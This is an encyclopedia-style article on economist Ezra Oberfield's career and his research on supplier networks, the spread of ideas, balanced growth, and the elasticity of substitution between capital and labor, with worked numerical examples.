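# Ezra Oberfield: career and research on production, growth and labor's share of income

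## Education, posts and collaborators

Ezra Oberfield is an American macroeconomist in Cornell University's economics department. He previously worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Princeton University. He studies economic growth and how an economy's income is divided between workers and the owners of capital (machines, buildings and equipment). Much of his research starts with a choice made by a single firm, such as which supplier to use, where to open a branch, or whether to buy a machine or hire another worker, and builds up to quantities that economists normally measure for a whole country.

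In a February 2024 interview, Princeton University's *Office Hours with Ezra Oberfield*, he explained why he works this way. He said that knowing why companies make the choices they do can help with the core questions of growth, such as "why some countries are richer and more productive than others." One project he discussed is about how chains such as Starbucks and Rite Aid decide where to put their stores.

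When wages rise, a country can end up using more machinery per worker even if no factory changes its methods. Factories that employ a lot of people now have higher costs than their rivals, so they charge more and lose customers to factories that rely on machines. An economist who looked only at individual factories would miss this change, and one who looked only at the national total would probably misread it.

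### Terms

The *labor share* is the fraction of a firm's, sector's or country's income that goes to workers. A bakery might have $300,000 left at the end of the year after paying other firms for flour, power and other supplies. If $180,000 of this goes to the staff and $120,000 to the owners of the ovens and the building, its labor share is 60 percent.

The *elasticity of substitution* is the percentage rise in capital per unit of labor when wages rise one percent relative to the cost of capital. If bakers' pay rises 10 percent, the cost of ovens stays the same, and the owner responds by using 5 percent more ovens per baker, the elasticity is 0.5.

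Labor's income relative to capital's is *wL*/*rK*, where *w* is the wage, *r* is the yearly cost of a unit of capital, and *L* and *K* are the amounts of labor and capital. When *w*/*r* rises by 1 percent, *K*/*L* rises by σ percent, where σ is the elasticity, so the ratio of the two incomes changes by roughly 1 − σ percent. In the bakery, with σ at 0.5, the 10 percent pay rise lifts the labor share from 60 to about 61 percent, because the owner economizes on bakers but not by enough to cancel out the higher pay. With σ at 1.5, the owner would install 15 percent more oven per baker, and the labor share would fall to about 59 percent. With σ at exactly 1, the share would not change. The same rise in wages can therefore raise or lower the labor share, depending on σ, which economists have to estimate. The arithmetic also assumes that the ovens stay the same. A new kind of oven that needs fewer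 bakers could lower the labor share with no change in wages, and much of the difficulty in this field is telling the two cases apart.

*Total factor productivity* is output relative to the combined labor and capital used to make it. If two bakeries have identical staff and ovens, and one bakes 1,000 loaves a day and the other 1,100, the second has 10 percent higher total factor productivity.

### Yale, Chicago and the Federal Reserve

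Oberfield earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and economics at Yale in 2003, then a master's degree (2006) and a doctorate (2010) in economics at the University of Chicago. His curriculum vitae (2022) lists two Lee Prizes from his years at Chicago, one for his core examination in price theory (Chicago's name for microeconomics) and one for a field examination in capital theory, money and banking. He also held two Chicago fellowships toward the end of his doctorate.

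From 2010 to 2013 he was an economist in the research department of the Chicago Fed, where two of his best-known projects first appeared as working papers. The *Ezra Oberfield* page on RePEc, an open index of economics research, lists a 2011 Chicago Fed paper on networks of suppliers and a 2012 one, with Devesh Raval, on capital and labor in manufacturing. *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal, published the first in 2018 and the second in 2021. Such lags are common in economics, so publication dates are a poor guide to the order in which he developed his ideas. His connection to the bank continued after he left, and the Chicago Fed's *Ezra Oberfield* page lists two pieces from 2016, both with Francisco Buera, on the spread of ideas.

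### The early papers

His first three journal articles have little in common. He wrote "Optimal Taxation over the Life Cycle" with Aspen Gorry, presented it at conferences in 2008 while still a student, and published it in the *Review of Economic Dynamics* in 2012. It is about how a tax system should treat people of different ages. An income tax that ignores age charges the same amount to a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old who earn the same salary, even though they differ in how much they have saved and how many working years they have left.

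"Commodity Money with Frequent Search", written with Nicholas Trachter, came out in the *Journal of Economic Theory* the same year. Commodity money is a useful good, such as silver or salt, that people accept in trade because they expect someone else to accept it from them later. In search models of money, traders must find one another before they can trade, and "frequent" refers to how often they get the chance to trade.

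Oberfield wrote the third, "Productivity and Misallocation During a Crisis: Evidence from the Chilean Crisis of 1982", alone, and it is the closest to his later work. Chile went through a severe recession and a banking crisis in the early 1980s. Misallocation means that labor and capital are in the wrong places. If a bank failure cuts off credit to the better of the two bakeries described above, some of its bakers and ovens may end up at the other. Together, the bakeries then produce fewer loaves with the same bakers and ovens. Their combined total factor productivity has fallen, although neither has become worse at baking. National totals cannot distinguish this from a loss of skill or technology, so telling them apart requires records of individual producers.

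The *Review of Economic Dynamics* published the Chilean article in 2013 and holds its data and code. EconPapers' *Details about Ezra Oberfield*, which draws on the RePEc index, lists 86 citations to the Chilean article, 19 to the tax article and 16 to the one on money. A later paper, on firms' purchases from other firms, also has "misallocation" in its title.

### Princeton

Oberfield joined Princeton as an assistant professor in 2013. The next year he became a faculty research fellow of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main network of academic economists in the United States, and an affiliate of CESifo, a research network based in Munich. CESifo also gave him its Distinguished Affiliate Award in macroeconomics, money and international finance that year. He was a John MacLean Jr. Presidential University Preceptor at Princeton from 2016 to 2019. He visited New York University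 in fall 2015, the University of Pennsylvania in spring 2016, and the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research in 2019–2020.

After the Chilean article, he published nothing in a refereed journal until 2017. He then published seven articles in five years, four of them in *Econometrica*. Two of the four appeared in March 2021, and Princeton announced his promotion a month later in *Ezra Oberfield Promoted to Associate Professor with Tenure* (2021).

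In 2021 he became an associate editor of the *Journal of Political Economy*, the *Journal of Economic Theory* and *Theoretical Economics*. His 2022 curriculum vitae listed his term at *Theoretical Economics* as ending in 2024, but the journal's *Editorial Board* page now lists 2027. He has also helped organize NBER meetings on growth and on economic fluctuations, and he coordinated a program area for the 2020 World Congress of the Econometric Society.

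### The move to Cornell

Oberfield's listed affiliation changed from Princeton to Cornell between March and September 2024. The February interview describes him as a Princeton professor, as does a March summary of his research on bank branches from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, BFI's *Banks in Space* (2024). CitEc's *Ezra Oberfield*, a citation profile built on RePEc data, lists him at Cornell, and the underlying author record is dated September 5, 2024. Authors update these records themselves, sometimes late, so the dates only roughly indicate when he changed jobs. Later documents, including the June 2025 version of the bank-branch paper, also list him at Cornell.

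His last documented rank is associate professor, at Princeton. The interview calls him "Professor of Economics", but American universities use that phrase loosely, so it may not mean a full professorship. Several online biographies are out of date. *Ezra Oberfield*, a page from Equitable Growth, the Washington research center that gave him a grant in 2015, still lists him as an associate professor at Princeton. PEDL, a program that funds research on firms in poor countries, lists him as an assistant professor there.

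### Collaborators

The PEDL biography divides his research into production networks, flows of ideas, and the split of income between capital and labor. Most of his co-authors have worked with him on just one of these topics, and some on more than one.

Oberfield and Raval estimate the elasticity of substitution for US manufacturing as a whole by building up from individual plants. Their article is Oberfield's most cited, with 147 citations to the published version, according to EconPapers. With Johannes Boehm, he studies how firms obtain their inputs, including how slow courts affect that choice. He and Boehm also have an unpublished project on growth and the splitting of production among more firms.

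Oberfield's most frequent co-author in recent years is Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, a former Princeton colleague now at the University of Chicago, by CitEc's count, which includes successive versions of the same paper. With Rossi-Hansberg, Trachter and Pierre-Daniel Sarte, Oberfield studied where companies put their plants and stores. *Banks in Space* (2025), written with Rossi-Hansberg, Trachter and Derek Wenning, examines how large banks spread across the country after the deregulation of the 1980s and 1990s. Another project, with Rossi-Hansberg and Gregor Jarosch, measures what people learn from their coworkers. Of these co-authors, Trachter, who is at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, has worked with Oberfield the longest, starting with the paper on commodity money.

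Oberfield also studies firm size in a newer project with David Argente, Sara Moreira and Venky Venkateswaran. He and Venkateswaran presented "Expertise and Firm Dynamics" in 2018, and by March 2024 the four had a draft of *Scalable Expertise*. Its central idea was scalability, defined as the extent to which a firm can apply what it knows across many products, markets or locations. The 2025 version emphasizes standardization, or how similar a firm's products are. In that version, each firm chooses how many products to make, how good to make them and how similar to make them. A firm with similar products can add another one cheaply, so it adds more, and the more products it has, the more it gains from keeping them similar. A coffee chain with one menu and one store layout is in roughly this position. Its costs rise less steeply as it grows than those of a rival that designs every café from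 scratch, and it expands more when demand picks up. Small initial differences between firms can therefore turn into large differences in size. The four also built a new measure of standardization to test the theory.

Oberfield has written with Buera about the spread of ideas between countries. Since at least 2016, he has also worked with Gene Grossman, Elhanan Helpman and Thomas Sampson on long-run growth and the labor share. The four began with balanced growth, a long-run path on which output and capital grow at constant rates and the labor share stays constant, and then studied what might make the labor share fall. Oberfield and Grossman then reviewed the competing explanations for its decline in the 2022 *Annual Review of Economics*.

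He wrote the theory of supplier networks by himself, as he did a 2023 working paper called "Inequality and Measured Growth".

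## Theoretical models of supplier networks, ideas and balanced growth

Oberfield's theory of supplier networks explains how a few producers can end up selling to many others. In *A Theory of Input–Output Architecture*, Oberfield (2018) lets each producer choose a supplier and derives the whole network from those choices. Economists often take the links between buyers and suppliers as given instead, using tables of which industries buy from which.

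### How producers choose suppliers

The model economy has a very large number of producers, and each is the only maker of one good. To make it, a producer needs labor and exactly one *intermediate input*, a good that one firm buys from another and uses up in production. A *technique* is a way of making one particular good out of another, and each technique has its own productivity, *z*. Techniques arrive at random. Some producers know several and others know none, and any other producer in the economy is equally likely to be the supplier. A producer with several techniques uses the cheapest one, where

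buyer's cost = (supplier's cost)^α × (wage)^(1−α) / *z*

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the input matters. If the supplier's cost falls by 1 percent, the buyer's cost falls by α percent. The formula uses the supplier's cost rather than its price because the buyer and supplier agree on the quantity that maximizes their joint gain, then divide the gain through a separate payment.

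Suppose a bakery can make bread with wheat flour from one mill or rye flour from another, and the wage is 1. Wheat flour costs 0.25 a unit to produce and rye flour costs 1, but the rye recipe suits the bakery better, with a *z* of 1.5 against 1 for wheat. If α is 0.2, a loaf costs about 0.76 with wheat and 0.67 with rye, so the bakery buys rye. If α is 0.5, the wheat loaf costs 0.50 and the rye loaf still costs 0.67, so it buys wheat. The bakery switches from the better match to the cheaper supplier when α, which measures how much inputs matter in production, rises above about 0.29.

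The mills have suppliers too and face the same kind of choice, so a loaf's cost depends on every technique along the chain behind it. Techniques further up the chain matter less. The bakery's own *z* enters at full strength, its supplier's to the power α, the next one's to the power α², and so on. Because producers depend on one another in this way, the economy could get stuck with nobody producing, because nobody's supplier produces, if Oberfield required only that no buyer and supplier could both gain by changing their contract. He therefore requires that no group of producers, even one as long as an entire supply chain, could do better by rewriting its contracts, which ensures that production is efficient.

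### Star suppliers

Every potential customer of the wheat mill makes a comparison like the bakery's. When α is high, most accept a poorer match to get the cheap flour, and the mill becomes what Oberfield calls a star supplier. He assumes that the productivity of techniques follows a power law, meaning that very good techniques are rare but not vanishingly so. He proves that the share of producers with at least *n* customers is roughly proportional to *n*^(−1/α) for large *n*. If α is 0.5, about 25 percent of producers with at least 100 customers have at least 200. If α is 0.8, about 42 percent do. This concentration comes from buyers' choices, because techniques arrive at random and *potential* customers are therefore much more evenly distributed.

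Less obviously, the prevalence of star suppliers does not depend on how much producers' costs differ. When techniques are more alike, suppliers' costs are more alike too, because those costs come from techniques further up the chain. A cheap supplier then has a smaller advantage, but its customers also give up less by accepting a poorer match, and the two effects cancel. Taking square roots shrinks the gaps in the bakery example, so that wheat flour costs 0.5 and the rye recipe's *z* is about 1.22, but the bakery still buys rye when α is 0.2 and wheat when it is 0.5. Suppliers can therefore differ enormously in size even when their costs are nearly the same. Standard theories of firm size rely instead on firms accumulating good and bad luck in productivity or demand over many years.

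Star suppliers also raise aggregate productivity, *Q*, which is proportional to

[Γ(1−α) × *m*]^(1/((1−α)ζ))

Here *m* measures how many techniques producers have to choose from, and ζ is larger when techniques are more alike. The 1/(1−α) in the exponent is a multiplier familiar from models with fixed links, where cheaper flour makes bread cheaper, which makes sandwiches cheaper. The new term is the gamma function, Γ(1−α), which rises with α because more supply chains then run through the most productive techniques. When α goes from 0.55 to 0.65, the multiplier rises from 2.2 to 2.9 and the gamma term grows by a factor of 1.3, before the exponent is applied.

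The exact formulas depend on the power law, but the independence from cost differences holds without it. In Oberfield's rough comparison across industries, French industries that spend more of their budget on intermediate inputs tend to have more very large firms, as the theory implies. The US estimates show the same pattern but are too imprecise to rule out no relationship. The predicted size distribution does not match that of actual firms, whose tail has an exponent close to 1. Star suppliers alone would produce an exponent of 1/α, which is close to 1 only if α is too. Oberfield suggests that 1/α may fit plants better than firms.

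Oberfield's model assumes that each producer uses a single input, which makes each supply chain a line and keeps the mathematics solvable. A real bakery buys flour, yeast, packaging and power, so its suppliers branch out like a tree, and cheap flour matters less if everything else is expensive. Oberfield lists the single input among the model's main simplifications, along with using the same α for everyone. Daron Acemoglu and Pablo Azar's *Endogenous Production Networks* (2020) drops the restriction by letting each product use any subset of the other products and giving each combination its own productivity. Producers can then add a cheaper input to what they already buy, whereas in Oberfield's model they can only swap one supplier for another. Oberfield's later work with Boehm on Indian plants also allows several inputs.

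### How ideas spread through trade

Other firms can be a source of ideas as well as goods, and the mathematics turns out to be similar. Buera and Oberfield (2020), in *The Global Diffusion of Ideas*, model a new idea as a combination of something original and something learned from another producer:

*q* = *z* × *q*′^β

The new idea's productivity is *q*, its original component is *z*, and the productivity of the producer who supplied the insight is *q*′. The parameter β, which Buera and Oberfield call the strength of diffusion, lies between 0 and 1. If one producer is four times as productive as another, the ideas it inspires will on average be 4^β times as productive as those inspired by the other. That factor is 1 (no difference) when β is 0, 2.3 when β is 0.6, and 3.5 when β is 0.9.

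When β is below 1, a good insight is harder to improve on than a poor one. Growth then stays steady only if ideas arrive ever faster. Better access to foreign ideas speeds up growth temporarily and leaves a country permanently more productive, but does not change the long-run growth rate.

In the main version of the model, producers learn from whoever sells goods in their country. Buera and Oberfield show that a single number, λ, can summarize each country's stock of knowledge, and that country *i*'s stock grows in proportion to

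*a*ᵢ × Σⱼ πᵢⱼ (λⱼ/πᵢⱼ)^β

where *a*ᵢ is the rate at which new ideas arrive and πᵢⱼ is the share of its spending that goes to goods from country *j*. The sum includes the country itself. The ratio λⱼ/πᵢⱼ reflects how productive country *j*'s sellers are. If *j* sells very little to *i*, only its best producers are getting past the trade barriers, so the few that do have a lot to teach.

A country that is almost closed to trade therefore gains most from its first imports, which come from exceptionally productive foreign firms and displace weak domestic ones that offered little to learn from. Later imports come from more ordinary firms. The conventional gains from trade, which come from buying goods where they are cheapest, follow the opposite pattern, since a cut in shipping costs is worth more to a country that already trades a lot. Free trade is not necessarily the best policy for learning.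 A firm that pays high wages has to be more productive to compete on price, so a country would learn more if it tilted its imports toward high-wage countries. Consumers in the model have no reason to do this because they care only about the goods.

Buera and Oberfield then calibrated the model, choosing its parameters to reproduce selected facts, using data on 64 countries from 1962 to 2000. They inferred trade costs from trade flows and prices, and set each country's arrival rate of ideas so that the model matched that country's measured total factor productivity. This match is exact by construction, so it is not evidence for the theory. The share of productivity growth that the model can produce from changes in trade costs is the informative result.

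Without diffusion (β = 0), changes in trade costs account for about 8 percent of total productivity growth and 10 percent of the variation in growth across countries. In the preferred calibration, with β at 0.6, they account for 26 percent of the variation. Their contribution to total growth peaks at over a quarter, when β is 0.7. In the calibrated model, trade accounts for more than a third of productivity growth in China, South Korea and Taiwan. China and India were among the most closed economies in 1962, and their total gains from trade were more than six times the conventional gains.

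These results depend heavily on β, and trade costs have large effects on growth only when β is in the middle of its range. Learning from others hardly matters when β is near 0. When it is near 1, only the very best insights matter, and any country that trades at all already has access to them, so further opening adds little. Buera and Oberfield get the value of 0.6 by assuming that the arrival rate of ideas in the United States grew as fast as its population, about 1 percent a year, a strategy they call "crude".

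The results also depend on whom producers learn from. If they learn from other domestic producers instead of from sellers, trade still helps because competition removes the weakest local firms, but trade's contribution rises only modestly with β. Both versions leave out foreign investment and deliberate imitation, which could also spread ideas across borders.

### Uzawa's theorem and schooling

Buera and Oberfield took each country's capital and schooling from the data. With Grossman, Helpman and Sampson, Oberfield studied how capital and schooling grow together.

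For much of the twentieth century, the United States seemed to be on a balanced growth path, with steady growth and a constant labor share. Grossman, Helpman and colleagues (*Balanced Growth Despite Uzawa*, 2017) report that output per person grew around 2 percent a year for almost 150 years, and that the labor share was stable from 1945 to about 2000.

*Capital-augmenting progress* is technical change that has the same effect as increasing the amount of capital. An oven that bakes twice as many loaves is as good as two ovens. A fall in the price of ovens has the same long-run effect, since the same savings buy more of them. From 1947 to 2013, the quality-adjusted price of equipment in the United States fell 3.8 percent a year relative to the price of consumption.

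In 1961 the economist Hirofumi Uzawa proved a theorem that makes these facts hard to reconcile. In a standard growth model with no schooling, balanced growth requires either an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of exactly 1 or no capital-augmenting progress.

On a balanced growth path, people invest a constant share of output, so the value of the capital stock grows as fast as output. If capital is also getting cheaper or better, effective capital grows faster than output, and therefore faster than effective labor. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.5, a 10 percent rise in effective capital per effective worker lowers the return on capital by about 20 percent relative to wages, and capital's income falls by about 10 percent relative to labor's. If this continues, labor's share of income keeps rising and capital's shrinks toward zero. With an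 elasticity of 1, the fall in the return would offset the rise in the quantity of capital, and the shares would stay constant. Most estimates, including Oberfield and Raval's for US manufacturing, are below 1.

Americans also spent more and more years in school over this period. Grossman and colleagues proved that this does not solve the problem if education is modeled in the usual way, which counts an educated worker as the equivalent of several uneducated ones. Schooling then adds to effective labor and so makes output grow faster, but effective capital still grows faster than output.

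Schooling has to do something more specific, which is to increase the demand for capital relative to labor. This happens if more capital raises the marginal product of schooling (the extra output from a little more of it) by proportionally more than it raises the marginal product of raw labor. An engineer might gain more from a better machine than a porter does, for instance. The exact condition is

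(1 − σ) γ_K = σ × (F_L/F_K) × ∂(F_s/F_L)/∂K × ṡ

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, γ_K is the rate of capital-augmenting progress (including the effect of falling prices), F_K, F_L and F_s are the marginal products of capital, labor and schooling, and ṡ is the rate at which schooling rises. With σ below 1, the left side is the downward pressure on capital's share and the right side is the upward pressure from schooling. If schooling stops rising, the right side is zero and Uzawa's theorem applies again.

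The condition does not guarantee that people will choose the right amount of schooling. Grossman and colleagues therefore looked for production functions that would lead them to, and found a class of the form

*Y* = *F*[D(s)^a × *AK*, D(s)^(−b) × *BL*]

Here *A* and *B* are the levels of technology for capital and labor, and D(s) is the share of people's time left for work when schooling is *s*. As capital accumulates, the payoff to education rises and people stay in school longer. The extra schooling raises the demand for capital by just enough to keep capital's share of income constant at (b−1)/(a+b−1). With *a* and *b* both equal to 2, that share is one third. Capital-augmenting progress of 2 percent a year then adds 1 percentage point to annual growth in income per person, while the share of time left for work shrinks by 1 percent a year. The result also holds in a version where people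 choose between training as managers and going straight to work.

Balanced growth in this model requires an elasticity below 1, schooling that keeps rising, and a production function that belongs to this class or at least behaves as if it did along the growth path. Grossman and colleagues acknowledge that this is a "knife-edge" restriction, but reply that economists already accept equally exact restrictions on preferences to get balanced growth. That is a fair point about the standards of the field, but it gives no reason to think that actual technology has this form. The best-known production function in which capital complements skill, published by Per Krusell and colleagues in 2000, does not belong to the class.

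Schooling that rises forever is also hard to take literally, since in the simplest version of the model working time shrinks toward zero. In a more realistic earlier version of the paper, Grossman, Helpman and colleagues (2016) give people longer lives and let each generation choose how many years to study. Educational attainment then rises by a steady amount over time, much as it did in the United States for long periods.

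*Inequality and Measured Growth* (Oberfield, 2023) also features balanced growth. In its model, households move on to new goods as they get richer, and goods with bigger markets get cheaper faster. When after-tax incomes are more unequal, rich and poor households buy fewer of the same goods, so measured productivity growth is lower and inflation for the poor exceeds inflation for the rich by more. Yet welfare improves at the same rate for everyone, regardless of inequality, because a price cut on a good loses its value to households once they move on from it.

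### What the models need from data

Oberfield proves that firms in his network model can differ greatly in size without differing greatly in cost, but the proof does not show that any actual firm is large for this reason. To show that, economists would at least need to know α, which they cannot get directly from company accounts. Suppliers with bargaining power charge more than their marginal cost, so the share of spending that goes to inputs is higher than α. Oberfield suggests using shipping costs instead, because a 1 percent increase in shipping costs at every link should reduce aggregate productivity by 1/(1−α) percent.

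In the model, a cheaper supplier lowers a buyer's cost, yet the costs of buyers and suppliers are uncorrelated among the links that producers use. This is because producers accept an expensive supplier only when the match is unusually good, which makes up for the higher input cost. A researcher who saw no correlation in data on who buys from whom might wrongly conclude that suppliers' costs do not matter.

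The diffusion model lacks a value for β, which Buera and Oberfield propose estimating from events that changed trade costs for reasons unrelated to productivity. The closure of the Suez Canal from 1967 to 1975, for example, lengthened some countries' shipping routes much more than others'.

Along the schooling model's balanced growth path, total output behaves as if the elasticity of substitution were exactly 1, even though the true elasticity is lower. National growth records are therefore of little use for testing the model. To distinguish the two elasticities, an economist would need to see how individual plants, or plants in different places, respond when wages differ.

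## Estimates from plant, court and worker records

In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2021) compare manufacturing plants (individual production sites) in parts of the US with different wages. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in US manufacturing is between 0.5 and 0.7. At that level, a rise in wages relative to the cost of capital raises labor's share of income, so cheaper machines cannot by themselves explain why the share fell.

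### Why national records are not enough

Suppose that over a decade wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of capital, and capital per worker rises 15 percent. The elasticity could be 1.5, or it could be 0.5 if new kinds of machines led firms to want 10 percent more capital per worker regardless of the wage. A second decade of data does not show which value is right, because technology may have shifted by a different amount. In 1978 Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved that records of output, inputs and marginal products over time cannot separate the two explanations without further assumptions.

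The unknown shift in this example is the *bias of technical change*, the change in technology that alters demand for capital relative to labor at unchanged wages and capital costs. Economists often deal with this problem by assuming the bias follows a simple path over time. Oberfield and Raval (2020) tried this in *Web Appendix for Micro Data and Macro Technology*, using manufacturing totals from 1970 to 2010. Assuming no bias, they estimated an elasticity of 1.91. The labor share fell while wages rose relative to the cost of capital, and without bias only an elasticity above 1 can produce that combination. Assuming a constant bias, they estimated 0.56, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.05 to 1.07.

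### From one plant to a whole sector

Comparing plants at a single date gives an elasticity for the typical plant, which can be far from the elasticity for the sector. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that plants with no ability to substitute at all can add up to an economy with an elasticity of 1. The missing piece is customers, who move to machine-intensive plants when higher wages push up prices at the others. Oberfield and Raval combine the two effects in one formula:

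σ_agg = (1 − χ)σ + χε

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution within plants. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage fall in the quantity a plant sells when its price rises 1 percent relative to its rivals' prices. The index χ measures how much plants differ in capital intensity:

χ = Σ θᵢ(αᵢ − α)² / [α(1 − α)]

Here αᵢ is capital's share of plant *i*'s spending on capital and labor, α is capital's share for the whole sector, and θᵢ is the plant's portion of the sector's spending. The numerator is the variance of capital shares across plants. The denominator is the largest possible value of that variance, which occurs when every plant uses only capital or only labor. If all plants have the same capital share, χ is 0 and customers have no reason to switch between plants.

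The formula follows from α being an average of the plants' capital shares, weighted by size. When relative wages rise 1 percent, each plant's capital share changes by αᵢ(1 − αᵢ)(σ − 1) percentage points as the plant adjusts its methods. Its weight in the average changes by (ε − 1)(αᵢ − α) percent, because wages are a smaller part of costs at a plant with a high capital share. Adding both changes across all plants gives the change in α, which gives the sector's elasticity.

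An invented sector has two plants with equal costs and capital shares of 0.2 and 0.4, and σ is 0.4 and ε is 4. The sector's capital share is 0.3, so χ is 0.01/0.21, or about 0.048, and the aggregate elasticity is about 0.57. If relative wages rise 10 percent, capital per unit of labor rises by about 4 percent at each plant but by 5.7 percent in the sector. Labor's share of cost rises by 1.0 point at the first plant and 1.4 points at the second, or 1.2 on average. The second plant, which is more capital-intensive, also grows from 50 to 51.5 percent of the sector's spending, which lowers labor's share by 0.3 points. Labor's share of the sector's cost therefore rises from 70 to about 70.9 percent.

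Real plants also buy materials, so a wage rise changes their total costs and sales less than in the example. Oberfield and Raval allow for this by replacing ε with an average of the demand elasticity and the elasticity of substitution between materials and other inputs. They then use the formula twice, first to go from plants to industries and then from industries to manufacturing as a whole.

### Estimates for US manufacturing

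The US Census of Manufactures covers more than 180,000 plants every five years. Plants hire locally but can buy machines from anywhere in the country, so two plants in the same industry may pay similar prices for capital and quite different wages. Raval used these wage differences in a 2019 paper, which supplies the plant-level estimates. He compared plants across commuting zones (groups of counties that share a labor market) in five censuses from 1987 to 2007. With σ at 0.4, plants in a zone with 10 percent higher wages should spend about 6 percent less on capital relative to labor. Because high-wage zones tend to stay that way for decades, these comparisons reflect how plants adjust in the long run.

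Raval's estimates of σ mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.5. They would be too close to 1 if local wages were high because of local technology or worker skills not recorded in the data. As a check, he used three sets of instruments, which are influences on local wages that should have no direct link to a plant's technology. One set uses the national growth of the non-manufacturing industries in which an area specializes, and another uses how well those industries pay. The third uses climate and terrain, since people will accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant. Growth in a local industry might directly affect the plants that sell to it, but the climate and terrain instruments avoid that problem. All three sets give elasticities between roughly 0.3 and 0.6.

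Comparing only plants within the same firm gives somewhat higher estimates, from 0.55 to 0.65. Oberfield and Raval suspect this is because large firms even out pay across their sites, so the true wage gaps are smaller than the local averages imply.

In 1987 the plant-level elasticity averaged 0.43 and χ averaged about 0.1 within industries. The resulting elasticity was 0.68 for the average industry and 0.72 for manufacturing as a whole. By 2007 the manufacturing figure had fallen to 0.54, about half of the drop because customers had become less sensitive to price. Higher wages can also cause some plants to close and others to open. When Oberfield and Raval allow for this, the plausible range averages 0.35 to 0.65.

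Oberfield and Raval also estimated the elasticity by comparing total manufacturing across areas. It came out above 1 when they weighted every area equally, and zero or negative when they gave more weight to areas with more output, probably because areas specialize in different industries. When they compared the same narrow industry across areas, they got 0.45 to 0.70, close to the figures built up from plants.

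### The fall in manufacturing's labor share

Oberfield and Raval use the elasticity to calculate how much the labor share should have moved in response to changes in wages and capital costs. They attribute the rest of the actual change to bias. The table shows their results in percentage points, with the bias split into two parts.

| Period | Change in labor share | Wages and capital costs | Bias: capital versus labor | Bias: profits |
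|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1999 | −7.6 | +3.0 | −7.6 | −3.0 |
| 2000–2010 | −8.7 | +0.9 | −4.1 | −5.5 |
| Whole period | −16.3 | +3.9 | −11.7 | −8.5 |

Biased technical change lowered manufacturing's labor share by about 20 percentage points, while rising relative wages raised it by about 4. Oberfield and Raval define bias broadly, as "any change in the economy that would alter relative factor demand", which includes offshoring and higher markups as well as automation. More than 8 of the 20 points come from a rise in profits as a share of income, which need not involve technology.

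Wages and capital costs pushed the labor share up by about a tenth of a point a year both before and after 2000, while the share's overall decline sped up sharply. An explanation that works only through cheaper or more plentiful capital would have trouble accounting for that acceleration. If the elasticity were 2, however, the bias would contribute 7 points instead of 20.

Two well-known 2014 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are above 1. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found 1.25, and Thomas Piketty found 1.3 to 1.6. When the elasticity is above 1, cheaper or more abundant capital can lower labor's share.

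Karabarbounis and Neiman compared long-run changes in capital prices and capital's share of income across countries. They had to assume that technical change raised the productivity of either labor alone or capital and labor equally, which Oberfield and Raval think is too restrictive. Most countries import nearly all their capital goods, so capital often gets cheaper when a country opens to trade, and governments often open to trade alongside other reforms. If those reforms also lower labor's share, the method wrongly attributes that decline to cheaper capital. Piketty relied on long-run national totals, in which capital and its share of income rose together. The problem that Diamond and his co-authors identified applies directly to those totals. Still, both rival estimates are for whole economies, so part of the gap could reflect a real difference between manufacturing and the rest of the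 economy.

Oberfield and Raval cannot rule that out, because the plant records they need exist only for US manufacturing. Their rough figure for the whole US economy, 0.62 to 0.76, uses elasticities for manufacturing and services from other papers.

The formula is also accurate only for modest price changes, because a large change would alter the plants' capital shares and sizes, and therefore χ. In the two-plant example, doubling relative wages would lower the aggregate elasticity from 0.57 to about 0.53. This matters for Oberfield and Raval's side calculation that the labor share in 2010 would have been 59 percent instead of 55 if wages had kept growing as fast as in 1954–1969, because 40 years of faster growth would add up to a large change. A lasting national rise in wages might also lead inventors to develop different machines. They show that the long-run elasticity would then lie between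 their estimate and 1.

### Slow courts in India

In Oberfield's network theory, a producer can pick the supplier that keeps its costs lowest. An Indian manufacturer may have to turn that supplier down because a dispute could take years to resolve in court. The risk is greatest for customized inputs, because a supplier that makes a part only one buyer can use has nobody else to sell it to if that buyer refuses to pay.

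In *Misallocation in the Market for Inputs* (2020), Boehm and Oberfield use India's annual survey of manufacturing plants from 2000/01 to 2012/13, which lists each plant's purchases product by product. They measure court delay by the average age of the civil cases pending in each state's High Court at the end of 2016. The average was lowest in Goa and Sikkim, at under a year, and highest in Uttar Pradesh and West Bengal, at about four and a half years.

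For each extra year of delay, the share of materials in a plant's costs falls by 1.67 percentage points more in industries that rely on customized inputs than in industries that rely on standardized ones. Plants in states with slow courts also buy relatively more standardized inputs. In the industries that need customized inputs, they do more of the work themselves. (A diamond polisher, for example, can buy cut stones, or buy rough ones and do the cutting too.)

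Slow courts could reflect some other problem in a state, so Boehm and Oberfield use the age of the High Court as an instrument. A new court starts without a backlog and accumulates one over time. India has mostly created new courts when it split a state, often after an ethnic or nationalist campaign that had little to do with how factories buy parts. The estimates with this instrument are usually slightly larger than those without it.

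To estimate how much court delays reduce productivity, they built a model in which producers choose both a production recipe and suppliers. They used a clustering algorithm to group plants with similar inputs, so that they would not attribute ordinary differences in technique to the courts. They estimated that if each state cut the average age of pending cases to one year, manufacturing productivity would rise by about 4 percent in the average state.

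The 4 percent estimate depends on the link between court delay and the estimated distortions across states. India has fewer than 30 states, so the estimate of that link is imprecise. The model also leaves out any effect of slow courts on lending, hiring and the market for standardized inputs, which would make the true loss larger.

### Learning from coworkers

In Buera and Oberfield's model of diffusion, producers learn from the firms that sell in their country. In *Learning from Coworkers* (2021), Jarosch, Oberfield and Rossi-Hansberg look for learning inside the workplace, using German social security records that cover everyone employed at a sample of establishments from 1999 to 2009.

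They first compare people who earn the same today but have different coworkers, holding constant age, education, occupation and time in the job. If a person's coworkers in the same occupation earn 10 percent more on average, that person earns about 0.7 percent more a year later and 2.1 percent more after ten years. Coworkers who earn more than the person matter three to five times as much as those who earn less, as one would expect if people learn mainly from those who know more. The pattern also holds for people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs and went to work elsewhere. This makes it unlikely that the original employer was just holding back pay until later, although the sample is small.

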